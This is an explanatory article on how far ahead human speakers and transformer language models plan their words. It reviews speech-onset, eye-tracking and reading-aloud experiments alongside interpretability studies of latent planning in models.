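# Measuring How Far Ahead Human Speakers and Language Models Plan Their Words

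## What planning scope means for a speaker and for a language model

Planning scope is how much of the coming output a speaker or language model has already prepared at a given moment. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, first through slips of the tongue and later by timing speakers, tracking their gaze and recording their brain activity. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside language models, have begun to investigate it in those models. Their papers often call it the planning horizon.

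A person might say "Bees are stinging a man" to describe a drawing, and a model might write it in a story. Before the first word, the speaker must at least know that the sentence will start with bees, but she may or may not have chosen "man" over "guy" or "victim". The model must have assigned some probability to "Bees" as the first word, but its internal state may or may not contain any information about a man.

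### From an idea to sounds

The idea behind the sentence, which psychologists call the message, has no word order. The example comes from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Language Production*, where the message consists of the concepts BEES, STING and MAN with roles attached: the bees act, and the man undergoes the action. In grammatical encoding, the speaker picks a word for each concept and arranges the words as the grammar requires. English puts the verb after the subject, where Japanese would put it at the end, and the plural "bees" takes "are". At this stage the speaker retrieves each word's lemma, an entry in the mental dictionary that carries the word's meaning and grammar but not its sound. Phonological encoding then adds the sounds, and articulation turns them into movements of the larynx, tongue and lips.

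Slips of the tongue suggest that speakers fetch a word and its sounds separately. Someone who means "chair" may say "couch", a wrong word with the correct sounds, or "bear", the right word with a wrong sound. Having a word on the tip of the tongue suggests the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that an Italian speaker who cannot find the sounds of the word for "pen" would still know that it takes "la" and not "il".

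Word boundaries do not apply in the same way at every stage, which matters for any count of "words ahead". Levelt (2000), in *Speech Production*, gives the example "Peter will select us". A speaker runs the last two words together as "si-lec-tus", so the final syllable contains sounds from both. The speaker therefore cannot assign the "t" of "select" to a syllable until the sounds of "us" are available.

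Speech is incremental, meaning that people start talking before they have prepared the whole utterance and prepare later parts while pronouncing earlier ones. *Incremental Sentence Generation* (Kempen and Hoenkamp, 1982) gave an early and strong version of this claim, in which a speaker can start with only a fragmentary idea of the content and work out the rest while talking. For example, a speaker who has already said "A man" when she works out that the man is being acted on can still finish grammatically by choosing a passive verb, as in "A man is being stung by bees". A well-formed sentence therefore doesn't prove that the speaker planned it as a whole.

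Speaking rates set a minimum on how far ahead speakers must plan. *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) reports that fluent speakers produce two or three words a second, or one every 330 to 500 milliseconds. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* cites an average of 600 milliseconds for encoding a single word and preparing its first syllable. A speaker who began preparing each word only after finishing the previous one could not keep up that rate, so some preparation has to happen earlier. Speakers often don't prepare far enough ahead to avoid hesitating. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts hesitations such as "um" at about one in every 20 words of spontaneous speech, and reports a consensus that people rarely, if ever, plan entire utterances before they start.

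### Why scope differs from stage to stage

A speaker can plan far ahead at one stage and barely ahead at another. Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, uses the sentence "The thief is stealing the painting" to contrast two accounts. Under the strong form of linear incrementality, the speaker thinks of the thief, retrieves "thief", thinks of the stealing, retrieves the verb, and reaches the painting last, so the message never gets much ahead of the words. Under hierarchical incrementality, the speaker first grasps the whole event, who did what to whom, and only then finds words for it piece by piece. The painting is then part of the message from the beginning, although the speaker may not yet have retrieved the word "painting".

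These accounts are hard to tell apart by observing speakers. Konopka points out that a speaker might plan a wide message and then put so much effort into the first few words that the traces of the wide plan disappear. The result would look almost the same as word-by-word planning.

Planning scope also differs between words and sounds. *Distinct Neural Processes for Memorizing Form and Meaning Within Sentences* describes an influential model of sentence production in which abstract word planning has a larger scope than sound planning. The evidence for this is that different speech errors occur at the two levels. For sounds alone, *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* lists proposed planning units that range from a single speech segment through the syllable to a whole prosodic phrase (a stretch of speech with its own melody and rhythm), so there may be no fixed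 unit. Time pressure and mental load can also shrink the scope, so any figure for planning scope has to be reported with the planning stage it refers to and the conditions under which the speaker was talking.

### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a transformer's two main components. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information within each position.

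Every token has a position, counted from the start of the text. At each position, the model starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token there, and revises it through a fixed series of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has 26 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information only from that position and earlier ones, and the perceptron then processes the result. The vector that comes out of a layer is called a hidden state. In the notation of *Where's the Plan?* (2026), $h_{\ell,i} \in \mathbb{R}^d$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at position $i$, a list of $d$ numbers. After processing 100 tokens, a 26-layer model has produced 2,600 hidden states, and a plan could be in any one of them or spread across many.

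After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token from these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, and adds it to the text. The same layers then run again at the new position. If the new token is "Bees", the model reads it as input and attends to everything before it, and "are" probably becomes a likely next token.

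This procedure allows planning but also limits it. A hidden state at an early position stays available to attention, so something the model computed before "Bees" can affect the choice of "man" four words later without appearing in the text. But a speaker who is not ready can wait or say "um", whereas a transformer uses the same layers for every token, however hard, and gets more computation only by writing more tokens. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) considers a sceptical argument that a system with constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. The paper accepts that the argument also applies to planning inside the model, but answers that simpler, heuristic planning remains plausible, as it is in people, whose general planning abilities are also limited.

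The draw adds another complication. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that predictions beyond the next token depend on the model's own outputs as well as on the text it was given. If a model has prepared for a sentence about bees and the draw then produces "A", whatever it prepared must fit that different opening or go unused.

A model can also write its plan down, for instance as an outline before an essay. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan is part of the output and implicit when it exists only in hidden activations. Anyone can read an explicit plan, so only implicit planning requires special instruments.

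### Forward planning, backward planning and improvisation

Maar and colleagues define forward planning as forming representations at earlier positions that encode properties of "goal tokens" at later positions. Backward planning is using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They call planning successful when the early representations causally contribute to the goal tokens and the tokens in between make the goal tokens more likely.

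Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, keep both names but add a causal requirement to the definitions. Given an input of $n$ tokens, forward planning requires a representation that causes the model to output a particular token or concept $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$. The condition on $k$ excludes the next token, which every language model predicts anyway. Backward planning requires that the representation also cause the model to write a context that licenses $t$, meaning preceding text into which $t$ fits.

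The two versions disagree about a representation that encodes a later word but has no effect on the output. Under Maar and colleagues' wording, it can count as forward planning, though not as successful planning. Hanna and Ameisen don't count it as planning at all, and they illustrate why with a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just written 4, a probe (a small classifier trained to read some property from hidden states) could probably tell that 10 will appear three numbers later. But the model needs only the last number and the rule "add two" to write the next one. The probe can succeed because 10 follows from 4 under that rule, although the model won't work out the 10 until it gets there. A model that always outputs the same token is even easier to predict, and it doesn't need to plan either.

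The stricter sense of forward planning is therefore safer for measurement. It requires that a model represent a later word early and that this representation cause the model to produce the word. A model can meet this requirement without backward planning, in which the later word also shapes an earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen consider the input "The capital of Texas", which a model continues with "is Austin". The model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning, but "is" would most likely have come next whatever the capital was, so it did not depend on Austin. In contrast, the natural ending for "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" leads the model to write "an" instead of "a", the model has also planned backward.

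The alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model chooses a word only when it reaches that word's position. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) draws the contrast for rhymed verse. An improvising model chooses the rhyme when it has to output it, while a planning model commits to a candidate ending before it writes the line and composes towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before starting the line that ended in it. The finished line can't show whether a model planned, because an improvising model also picks each word to suit the words before it. Its endings therefore fit their beginnings too, much as the passive verb made it possible to complete the sentence that began with "A man".

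### What "how far ahead?" can ask

Planning scope can refer to the information about later words that is present at a given moment, the information that the speaker or model uses, or what must be ready before output can start. These can differ widely for the same sentence.

Presence is the weakest of these. In people, a word can become active without any intention to say it. For example, thinking of a chair also activates "couch" and "stool", because the concepts share features, but the speaker normally says neither. In models, *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates two reasons why a hidden state might contain information about the future. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something at step $t$ that is irrelevant to its current prediction but useful at a later step $t + \tau$. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that matter most at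 step $t$ are the same ones that would help most at $t + \tau$, so the hidden state contains information about the future without any extra computation. The experiments suggested that breadcrumbs better explain small models such as GPT-2, and that pre-caching becomes more important in larger ones.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs reading for Gemma 2. A linear map trained to predict tokens up to five places ahead relied less on pre-cached features than on features that directly help predict the next token. This finding is about what such a map usually relies on in ordinary text, and it does not rule out planning on particular occasions. Pre-caching is also narrower than planning. A representation of "accountant" that helps the model choose "an" is useful for the very next token, so it does not meet the definition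 of pre-caching, even though it is exactly what Hanna and Ameisen look for.

*Where's the Plan?*, which studies rhyming couplets, distinguishes between information that can be decoded from a model's hidden state and information that the model causally uses. A layer and position contain a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word from the hidden state there substantially better than at other positions. Comparing positions already helps with a case like 0, 2, 4, 6, where the future can be predicted about equally well from every position. A position with such a representation may still not be a "causally active planning site". It is one only if replacing the hidden state there with one from a run that is heading for a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

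Psychologists who study words usually ask about readiness, the minimum a speaker must have planned before starting to speak. Zhao and Yang (2016), in *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental*, define lexical planning scope as how far ahead speakers plan their words before they start an utterance, and the answers they review range from the first content word to a phrase or a clause. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a fluent speaker must have selected the lemma and the initial sound of the first content word, and the rest is open to debate. The language can raise this minimum. In French, as *Tracking the time course of multi-word noun phrase production with ERPs* points out, the form of the article and of many adjectives before a noun depends on the noun, so a speaker may need to know something about the noun before she can say "le" or "l'". A speaker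 can still prepare more than she needs, so an experiment that finds a wide scope does not show that the scope was necessary.

At each step, a transformer has to produce only a set of probabilities for one token. Any preparation beyond that is optional, and its extent seems to vary with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that the computation before the next token was informative mainly about the next few tokens when models wrote strings from an artificial grammar, but also about tokens further ahead when they had to find a path through a graph. The paper measured mutual information, the statistical dependence between a compressed summary of the computation and the later tokens, which is better evidence that the information is present than that the model needs it. The model also uses the same number of layers for its first token however much it has prepared, whereas a person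 who wants more of the sentence ready can delay the first word, and psychologists can time that delay.

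## Speech onset latency: what a delay before speaking shows

Speech onset latency is the time between a picture or cue appearing and the speaker starting to talk. Psychologists use it to estimate planning scope because a speaker who prepares more before the first word should say that word later.

### Subtracting one latency from another

A single latency is hard to interpret because, besides planning the words, a speaker has to look at the picture, recognise the objects in it, decide what to say about them and start moving the mouth. Hardy, Segaert and Wheeldon (2020), in *Healthy Aging and Sentence Production*, timed people as they described moving pictures. Those aged 18 to 25 took 843 milliseconds on average to start, and those aged 64 to 80 took 991. The older adults might have started later because they planned further ahead or because they were slower to recognise the pictures.

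Researchers therefore compare two sets of utterances that begin with the same words but differ in how difficult a later part is to prepare. They subtract one mean latency from the other:

$$\Delta = \bar{L}_{\text{hard}} - \bar{L}_{\text{easy}}$$

The time that both sets need for seeing, recognising and articulating cancels out. Under the linking assumption, speakers finish whatever they plan in advance before they start talking, so only extra difficulty in that part delays the first word. If so, the later part is inside the planning scope when $\Delta$ is positive and outside it when $\Delta$ is zero. Both conclusions can be wrong. A positive $\Delta$ may come from a difference between the two sets other than planning, and $\Delta$ may be zero even though speakers prepared the later word, because preparing it may not delay their start.

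### Longer opening phrases

Smith and Wheeldon (1999) applied this logic to phrases. Their speakers watched moving pictures and described the movement with sentences like "The dog and the hat move above the fork" or "The dog moves above the hat and the fork". Both sentences start with "the dog" and name the same three objects, but the hat is part of the opening phrase only in the first. *Planning in sentence production* (Martin, Crowther and colleagues, 2010) reports that speakers took significantly longer to start speaking when the opening phrase was more complex. Researchers usually interpret this as evidence that people plan one phrase at a time, so they plan "the hat" before saying "the dog" only if both are in the same phrase.

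Hardy and colleagues repeated the design with 105 people from the two age groups. Each person described 80 experimental displays, mixed with 220 others that required different sentences and made the next one harder to predict. The mean latency was 935 milliseconds for complex opening phrases and 895 for simple ones, so $\Delta$ was 40 milliseconds. $\Delta$ was almost the same for the younger adults (40) and the older ones (41), so the older group's slower start is no evidence that they planned more of the sentence.

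A delay of 40 milliseconds doesn't show what the speakers were doing in that time. They could have been retrieving the word "hat" or building a longer phrase. To separate the two, Hardy and colleagues borrowed a technique from Wheeldon, Ohlson and colleagues' *Lexical availability and grammatical encoding scope during spoken sentence production*. On half the trials, speakers saw a picture of the second object for one second before the full display appeared. If they normally retrieve "hat" before starting to speak, this preview should let them start sooner.

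The preview saved 74 milliseconds when the hat was in the opening phrase and 26 when it came later. If trials with and without a preview counted equally in the averages, these savings imply the following approximate latencies:

| | Complex opening phrase | Simple opening phrase | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 972 ms | 908 ms | 64 ms |
| With preview | 898 ms | 882 ms | 16 ms |

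Previewing one object removed about three quarters of the delay. Faster recognition of the picture can't easily explain this, because the same preview would have helped recognition in both kinds of sentence. Hardy and colleagues cite earlier work in which a written word worked as well as a picture, which suggests that the preview helps speakers retrieve the name. So before saying "the dog", speakers probably did at least some of the work of retrieving "hat", and more of it when the two words shared a phrase.

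The result doesn't convert directly into a number of words. Even 64 milliseconds is far less than the average of about 600 milliseconds it takes to encode a single word. Speakers may have prepared both names largely in parallel, or waited for the second name only occasionally. The mean would be the same if they waited 64 milliseconds longer every time or 320 milliseconds longer on one trial in five.

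The opening phrase wasn't a strict limit on planning, since the younger adults also started sooner after a preview of an object outside it. The older adults didn't, and the preview led them to make more errors. Even within the phrase, a preview doesn't always help. Hardy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with sentences like "The drum, the star and the hat move above the crab", in which a preview of the hat gave no reliable benefit. Speakers may plan the structure of a long phrase but retrieve only its first two nouns before they start speaking.

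### Other causes of a delay

When the dog and the hat move together, the speaker has to take them in as a group, which might take longer than following the dog alone and so explain the delay. Later experiments, which Hardy and colleagues review, used stationary pictures and sentences like "The drum and the package are below the squirrel". Speakers still took longer to start when the sentence began with the longer phrase.

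The delay may also arise because "moves", the second content word in the simple sentences, is repeated so often that it is easier to retrieve than "hat". Researchers tested this by changing the verb from trial to trial, and the delay remained. The delay also appeared in Japanese, where the verb comes last and so can't be the second content word in either kind of sentence.

Building the sentence structure takes time too. In another experiment by Hardy and colleagues, people said sentences like "The spoon and the car move up" immediately after describing a different pair of objects. They started speaking after 953 milliseconds if the previous sentence had the same structure, such as "The eye and the fish move apart", and after 994 if it had a different one. Because the two sentences shared no objects, retrieving the objects' names can't explain the 41-millisecond difference. Building the structure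 could also account for some of the delay before a longer phrase, including the 16 milliseconds or so that remained after a preview.

These alternatives matter for current work that treats onset time as a measure of planning scope. Prystauka, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Predicted Brain Age for Explaining Variability in Language*, tested 82 people aged 60 to 81 on short phrases. Each display had four pictures, and a red frame marked the two to mention. A horizontal frame called for a coordinate phrase such as "The cone and the grape", and a vertical frame called for a prepositional phrase such as "The cone above the grape". The researchers expected speakers to plan the coordinate phrase as a larger unit. On half the trials the second object appeared in two colours, so the speaker had to specify the colour, as in "the pink grape".

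Speakers started coordinate phrases later than prepositional ones. The Bayes factor was 7.9, meaning the data were about eight times as likely if phrase type made a difference as if it didn't. They also started later when they had to add the colour, with a Bayes factor above 100. We would expect both results if onset time reflects how much people prepare.

How the two effects combine is harder to explain. If speakers leave the grape for later in "The cone above the grape", having to call it pink should delay them less than in "The cone and the grape". But the Bayes factor favoured no such interaction by about 40 to 1. Apparently speakers took the colour into account before starting either type of phrase. They may have done so only in planning the message, since anyone who sees two grapes has to compare them to know that "pink" is needed. The difference between phrase types could also have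 a visual cause, because one type always had a horizontal frame and the other a vertical one. Using the same display for both would remove this problem.

Konopka studied message difficulty directly. Her speakers described events with sentences like "The tailor is cutting the dress". When the picture contained another dress, they had to say "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". This affected how soon they started speaking, although the dress comes last in the sentence. Konopka concluded that speakers include basic information about the last object in their early message, which is a weaker claim than saying they have already chosen the words for it. She also varied the complexity of the dress in pictures with only one, where speakers could simply say "the dress". This makes it possible to check whether a dress that is harder to process visually delays speech even when speakers don't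 need to describe it in more detail.

### Spoken sums and the pressure to start

Speakers may also wait because they are under no pressure to start quickly. Ferreira and Swets (2002) tested this with arithmetic in *How Incremental Is Language Production?* In their first experiment, 96 people added pairs of two-digit numbers and said the answer aloud. A third of them said only the sum, a third said "[sum] is the answer", and the rest said "The answer is [sum]". The researchers varied the difficulty of the tens and the ones separately. In 21 + 22 both columns are easy, in 21 + 26 the ones are harder, and in 21 + 62 the tens are harder.

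Someone who plans word by word could say "The answer is" while still adding, but none of the groups did this to any noticeable extent. In problems that needed no carrying, harder tens digits delayed the start of speech by 203 milliseconds and harder ones digits by 274, with the same pattern for all three forms of answer. Mean latencies for the three forms were 2,299, 2,307 and 2,281 milliseconds, so people who could begin with "The answer is" waited about as long as people who had to begin with the sum.

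On its own, this experiment would suggest that speakers plan the whole sentence before they start, but they may just have been cautious about starting, because they had been told to make sure of the answer and had no reason to hurry. In the second experiment, 50 people used only the form "The answer is [sum]" and had to start speaking before a shrinking bar on the screen ran out and a loud beep sounded. The bar lasted an unpredictable two to four seconds. Ferreira and Swets also kept the problem on the screen during the answer and mixed in easier problems with a one-digit number, so the deadline wasn't the only change.

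For the same two-digit problems, mean latency fell from 2,281 to 634 milliseconds, yet 96% of answers were correct. The shorter latency is close to the 608 milliseconds that people needed to read a single printed word aloud in an earlier study that Ferreira and Swets cite. A harder ones column still delayed the start, from 621 to 647 milliseconds, but a harder tens column no longer did. Speakers now took longer to say the sentence, which lasted 1,771 milliseconds on average instead of 1,232. They stretched out "The answer is" when either column was harder, so they were evidently still calculating while they spoke.

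Speakers under pressure finished about a second sooner, counting both the delay and the sentence. Speakers in the first experiment could have worked this way but did not. Ferreira and Swets concluded that speakers can choose how far to plan before they start, and that the language production system does not force them to begin as soon as the first word is ready.

The remaining 26 milliseconds are weaker evidence about word planning. Ferreira and Swets took the delay as a sign that speakers had planned to the end of the sentence, because the ones digit is its last word. But if speakers had prepared the words in order, harder addition in the tens column should have delayed them too, because the tens come first. The delay may instead come from starting the sum, since many people learn to add the ones column first. In any case, addition is part of working out the message, since a speaker can't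 choose "forty-seven" before knowing that the answer is 47.

The easier problems also produced an effect in the wrong direction. Speakers started sooner when the tens were supposedly hard (584 milliseconds against 603). Ferreira and Swets attributed this to the numbers they had chosen. The hard tens were always 6 or 7, and the other digits were mostly smaller, so the tens column was easier to pick out on the screen. The difference in latency probably had more to do with reading the display than with planning an answer.

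Experiments with ordinary words also cast doubt on a fixed planning scope. Ferreira and Swets describe work by Wheeldon and Lahiri (1997), whose Dutch speakers answered questions with sentences like "Ik zoek het water" ("I seek the water"). When they answered as quickly as possible, their latency depended only on the complexity of the first phonological word, a unit that can combine a main word with a short unstressed one. When Wheeldon and Lahiri asked speakers to prepare carefully, latency depended on the whole utterance. But in experiments by Griffin and colleagues, which Ferreira and Swets also cite, people said "They saw the" followed by the name of a pictured object, and their latency depended on how common that name was. This is better evidence that speakers had started to retrieve the final word itself than a delay before answering a sum would be.

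Cognitive load may have a similar effect to a deadline. Konopka cites Wagner, Jescheniak and Schriefers (2010) as evidence that speakers plan less of the message in advance when the load is heavier. Planning scope also varies without any such manipulation. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* lists the speaker's own production speed among the things scope depends on, and Konopka (2011), in *Planning ahead*, says an upper limit is hard to establish partly because scope differs among speakers.

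### When the latency does not change

A $\Delta$ of zero could mean that speakers planned the later word only after they had started talking. Measuring how long they take to say the sentence can help check this. *Linguistic experience and processing speed differentially affect lexical retrieval and structural assembly* treats latency and duration as complementary, with latency mainly reflecting planning before speech and duration reflecting planning during it. In the sums under a deadline, harder tens made no difference to the latency, but they lengthened "The answer is" from 735 to 765 milliseconds and the tens word itself from 453 to 506. The comparison of tens words needs some caution because the words differed between conditions, but "The answer is" was the same in both.

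Ganushchak and Chen (2016), in *Incrementality in Planning of Speech During Speaking and Reading Aloud*, had Dutch speakers listen to a short story and then describe a picture with a sentence such as "The frog catches the fly". They started speaking 62 milliseconds sooner if the story had mentioned a fly (1,841 ms against 1,903 ms). Another group heard the same stories but read the sentence from a screen, and the mention made no reliable difference to their start times (827 ms against 834 ms). It did affect how long they looked at the word "fly", but apparently too late to change when they started speaking. Someone describing a picture has to understand the event before choosing a sentence, whereas a reader can begin with the first word on the screen.

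A null effect can also hide a word that speakers did prepare in advance. Suppose that they prepare two words at the same time and start when both are ready. If the words take $T_1$ and $T_2$, and everything else takes $c$, the latency is

$$L = c + \max(T_1, T_2)$$

If the first word takes 600 milliseconds to prepare and the second takes 450, adding 100 milliseconds to the second does not change the latency, because the second word is still ready before the first. An experimenter looking only at latency would wrongly conclude that the second word was outside the planning scope. An easier first word would reveal the effect, because with a $T_1$ of 400 milliseconds, the same change to the second word would delay speech by the full 100 milliseconds.

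This test has a weakness, because an easy first word may also change how speakers plan. According to Konopka, people can plan the names of two objects in parallel if the first is easy, but not if it is difficult. An effect that appears only with an easy first word could therefore mean that speakers prepare the second word early whether or not the first is easy, or that they do so only when the first leaves them time. Tracking when the speaker looks at the second object, or playing a distractor word related to its name, can help to distinguish these explanations because both methods follow the second word directly.

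## Eye movements: how far the gaze runs ahead of the voice

Speech onset latency gives one number for each sentence. An eye tracker records where a speaker is looking from the moment a picture appears until she stops talking, so researchers can follow planning after the first word as well as before it.

Researchers take two measures from such recordings. When people describe a picture, they tend to look at each thing shortly before they name it. The lead is the time from the start of that look to the start of the name, and under the linking assumption speakers spend it preparing the name. When people read aloud, the eye-voice span is how far their eyes are ahead of their voice. Both are usually shorter than a second, but readers don't have to find the words as people describing a picture do, because the words are already on the page.

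### Looking at a picture before describing it

In *What the Eyes Say about Speaking*, Griffin and Bock (2000) compared the eye movements of people describing pictures of simple events with those of observers who only had to understand the events. At first the two groups looked at the pictures in similar ways. Griffin and Bock concluded that speakers quickly take in what is happening and choose the subject of the sentence for its part in the event, not because it stands out visually.

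Speakers then looked at the things in the picture in the order in which they mentioned them. This held when the picture's orientation, the characters' roles or the sentence structure changed. *What the eyes say about speaking* reports that the gaze led the voice by less than a second, which fits the idea that people retrieve words one after another while they talk.

According to *Cognitive constraints on advance planning of sentence intonation*, speakers usually spend the first 400 to 600 milliseconds dividing their looks among the characters they are going to mention, then concentrate on one character at a time, in order of mention. Someone naming a single object also looks at it for a long time before naming it, but in sentence descriptions these long looks come later, about 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appears. Griffin and Bock argued that speakers use the early period to build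 a conceptual frame for the event, which guides what follows.

Researchers dispute whether people grasp the whole event in that early period. If speakers plan word by word (linear incrementality), looks at one character should rise steeply from the beginning and stay high. If they start from the whole event (hierarchical incrementality), they should look at both characters first and settle on one later. But researchers also disagree on where message planning ends and word planning begins, and Konopka notes that some earlier studies analysed the first 400 milliseconds while others analysed the period from 200 to 600 milliseconds.

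The early looks are hard to interpret. A speaker who at first looks more at the thief than at the painting in a picture of a theft may still have noticed the painting, because she has to know something about both to recognise that the thief is the one acting. If people who aren't going to speak look at the picture in the same way, the early looks are good evidence that speakers understand the event but weaker evidence that they are already preparing a sentence.

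People may also take in part of the event without looking at it directly. In Ganushchak and Chen's experiment, speakers describing a frog catching a fly first looked at the frog after 337 milliseconds on average, and at the fly after 833. If they grasped the event within 400 or 600 milliseconds, they must often have done so with the fly at the edge of their vision.

### When the last phrase is harder

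Konopka's experiment with the tailor and the dress looks for early planning at the end of the sentence, where English speakers have the least reason to do it. She tested 51 students on 64 events, each in four versions:

| | Dress with no extra feature | Dress with an extra feature |
|---|---|---|
| One dress in the picture | "the dress" | "the dress" |
| Two dresses in the picture | "the long dress" | "the dress with sleeves" |

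"The tailor is cutting" stayed the same throughout, and the top right version is the control for visual complexity.

Speakers took about 2,039 milliseconds to start. A second dress delayed them by 156 milliseconds and the extra feature by 150. The feature delayed speech about as much when speakers could ignore it as when they had to mention it, so at least some of the delay probably came from looking at a more complicated dress. But the estimated difference between those two cases was 39 milliseconds with a standard error of 101, so a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed.

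Between 200 and 600 milliseconds, speakers were already looking less at the tailor and more at the dress if there was a second dress or an extra feature. In Konopka's statistical model, the second dress lowered the odds that a speaker was looking at the tailor by about 45%, and the extra feature lowered them by about 57%. This early shift is hard to reconcile with strict word-by-word planning.

Konopka also asked how much detail about the dress speakers include so early. Her two measures of how hard an object was to describe were how much people disagreed about its name and how long the phrase for it was. When an adjective was enough to identify the object, speakers looked more at objects that were harder to describe. When they needed a longer phrase such as "with sleeves", they looked less at the harder objects and kept their eyes on the tailor. Konopka suggests that speakers quickly estimate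 how much work the object will take and postpone it if it will take a lot. In her view, the early message includes the fact that the object is a dress and a kind of tag that it will need a modifier, but not the modifier itself.

The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence that the dress matters early. Konopka controlled the number of dresses and their features, but not the difficulty of the names, which varied from picture to picture along with any other differences between the pictures. She also thinks it unlikely that speakers were retrieving the object's name before 600 milliseconds, so they would have had to estimate its difficulty without the word.

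After 600 milliseconds, speakers were about to name the tailor, so one would expect them to concentrate on him. Looks at the tailor did peak at around 1,000 milliseconds in all four versions, but the peak was lower for the harder dresses. If speakers had dealt with the dress first and then given the tailor the usual amount of time, the peak should have come later for those dresses. Speakers spent less time looking at the tailor when the dress was harder, even though "the tailor" was no easier to say, so looking time can't be a pure measure of how long they need to prepare a name.

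Konopka argues that visual differences between the pictures can't be the whole explanation, because a brief distraction should have worn off by then. But speakers also looked less at the tailor after 600 milliseconds when there was only one dress and they didn't have to mention its sleeves, so a lasting effect doesn't necessarily come from planning. This control is imperfect, though, because speakers mentioned the extra feature anyway in about one in eight descriptions of such pictures. Konopka left those sentences out, but they suggest that the feature sometimes became part of the message even when it wasn't needed.

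The experiment still gives good reason to distinguish how far ahead speakers plan their message from how far ahead they plan their words. Some information about the dress influenced speakers within 600 milliseconds, more than a second before they said "the tailor". But they generally moved their eyes from the tailor to the dress only around the time they began to speak, as we would expect if they retrieved the word "dress" later.

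How many of their words speakers have planned when they start talking may depend on the first noun phrase. Speakers started later when the phrase for the person acting was short, and Konopka suggests that a short phrase left them time to plan further ahead.

### The eye-voice span in reading aloud

Laubrock and Kliegl (2015), in *The eye-voice span during reading aloud*, recorded the eyes and voices of 32 people reading 144 German sentences. Human scorers listened to the recordings and marked where each spoken word began and ended. On average, readers started to say a word 561 milliseconds after they first looked at it. A spoken word lasted 293 milliseconds, so at that rate the eyes were ahead by

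$$\frac{561\ \text{ms}}{293\ \text{ms per word}} \approx 1.9\ \text{words}$$

Readers started saying the word 254 milliseconds after looking away from it, which is about 0.9 words of speech. Individual readers' average spans ranged from 428 to 781 milliseconds, which would be 1.5 to 2.7 words at the same speech rate.

The span is somewhat larger when measured in letters. When readers first looked at a word, their eyes were 16.2 letters ahead of the voice. The sentences had about 6.4 characters per word, counting spaces, so this is roughly 2.5 words. Part of the difference arises because the span in milliseconds ends when the reader begins to say the word, while the span in letters runs to the point inside the word where the eye has landed. Laubrock and Kliegl say that someone looking at one word is typically pronouncing the word two places before it.

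Readers seem to keep this distance under control. The span shrank from 16.2 letters at the start of a look to 9.7 at the end, and varied less at the end. When the span was large at the start, readers looked at the word for longer, looked at it again or went back to an earlier word. They could have moved their eyes faster, since people read silently faster than they read aloud. Laubrock and Kliegl's explanation for the delay is that readers quickly turn print into a sound code, hold it in a limited memory buffer until they can pronounce it, and slow their eyes down when the buffer is getting full.

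An older method gave much larger spans. Experimenters switched off the light while someone was reading aloud and counted how many more words the person could say, typically six to ten. The reader may have guessed some of these words, or seen them without looking at them directly. Laubrock and Kliegl suggest that this method may measure how much people can hold in mind under the best conditions, whereas eye tracking measures how much they normally hold while new words keep coming in.

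Buffering is not specific to choosing words, or even to language. According to the studies that Laubrock and Kliegl review, typists and pianists also look ahead of their hands, by a fairly constant interval of around a second. *When the Eyes No Longer Lead* (Silva, Reis and colleagues, 2016) measured how long readers looked at the next word before they had said the current one. The words were common, rare or made up, and readers could read the made-up ones only by converting letters into sounds. Readers overlapped the two words more when reading was more automatic, as it is with familiar words.

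A reader with an eye-voice span of two words is keeping about two words ready to pronounce. Because the text supplies those words, the span does not measure how far ahead she decides what to say, which limits any comparison with a language model that generates its own content.

### Describing and reading the same events

Ganushchak and Chen's study allows a more direct comparison of the two tasks, because its second group read aloud the picture descriptions that the first group had produced, with standard sentences in place of any errors. Each group had 31 people, of whom 30 supplied usable data. The averages, in milliseconds after the picture or sentence appeared, were as follows:

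| | Describing | Reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the subject ("frog") | 337 | 312 |
| First look at the object ("fly") | 833 | 1,279 |
| Start of speech | 1,872 | 830 |

People describing the picture looked at the fly about 1,040 milliseconds before they started speaking, while readers looked at the word "fly" about 450 milliseconds after they started speaking. Ganushchak and Chen give the second gap as about 1,000 milliseconds too, but that doesn't match their own averages. They concluded that people plan in larger units when describing a picture than when reading aloud.

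That conclusion is reasonable if "plan" includes working out the message. It is less certain for words, because people may look at the fly early only to find out what the frog is doing. People describing the picture looked at the fly for about 550 milliseconds on their first visit but for more than 1,800 milliseconds in total, so about 70% of that time came after the first visit. They could have taken in the event on the first visit and retrieved the word "fly" on a later one, and we can't rule this out from the time of the first look.

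The comparison has other limits. The two groups consisted of different people, and the order of words in a printed sentence guides where readers look next, whereas a picture has no such order. A reader can also make out letters up to 10 or 15 characters to the right of where she is looking, so she may know something about "fly" before her eyes reach it.

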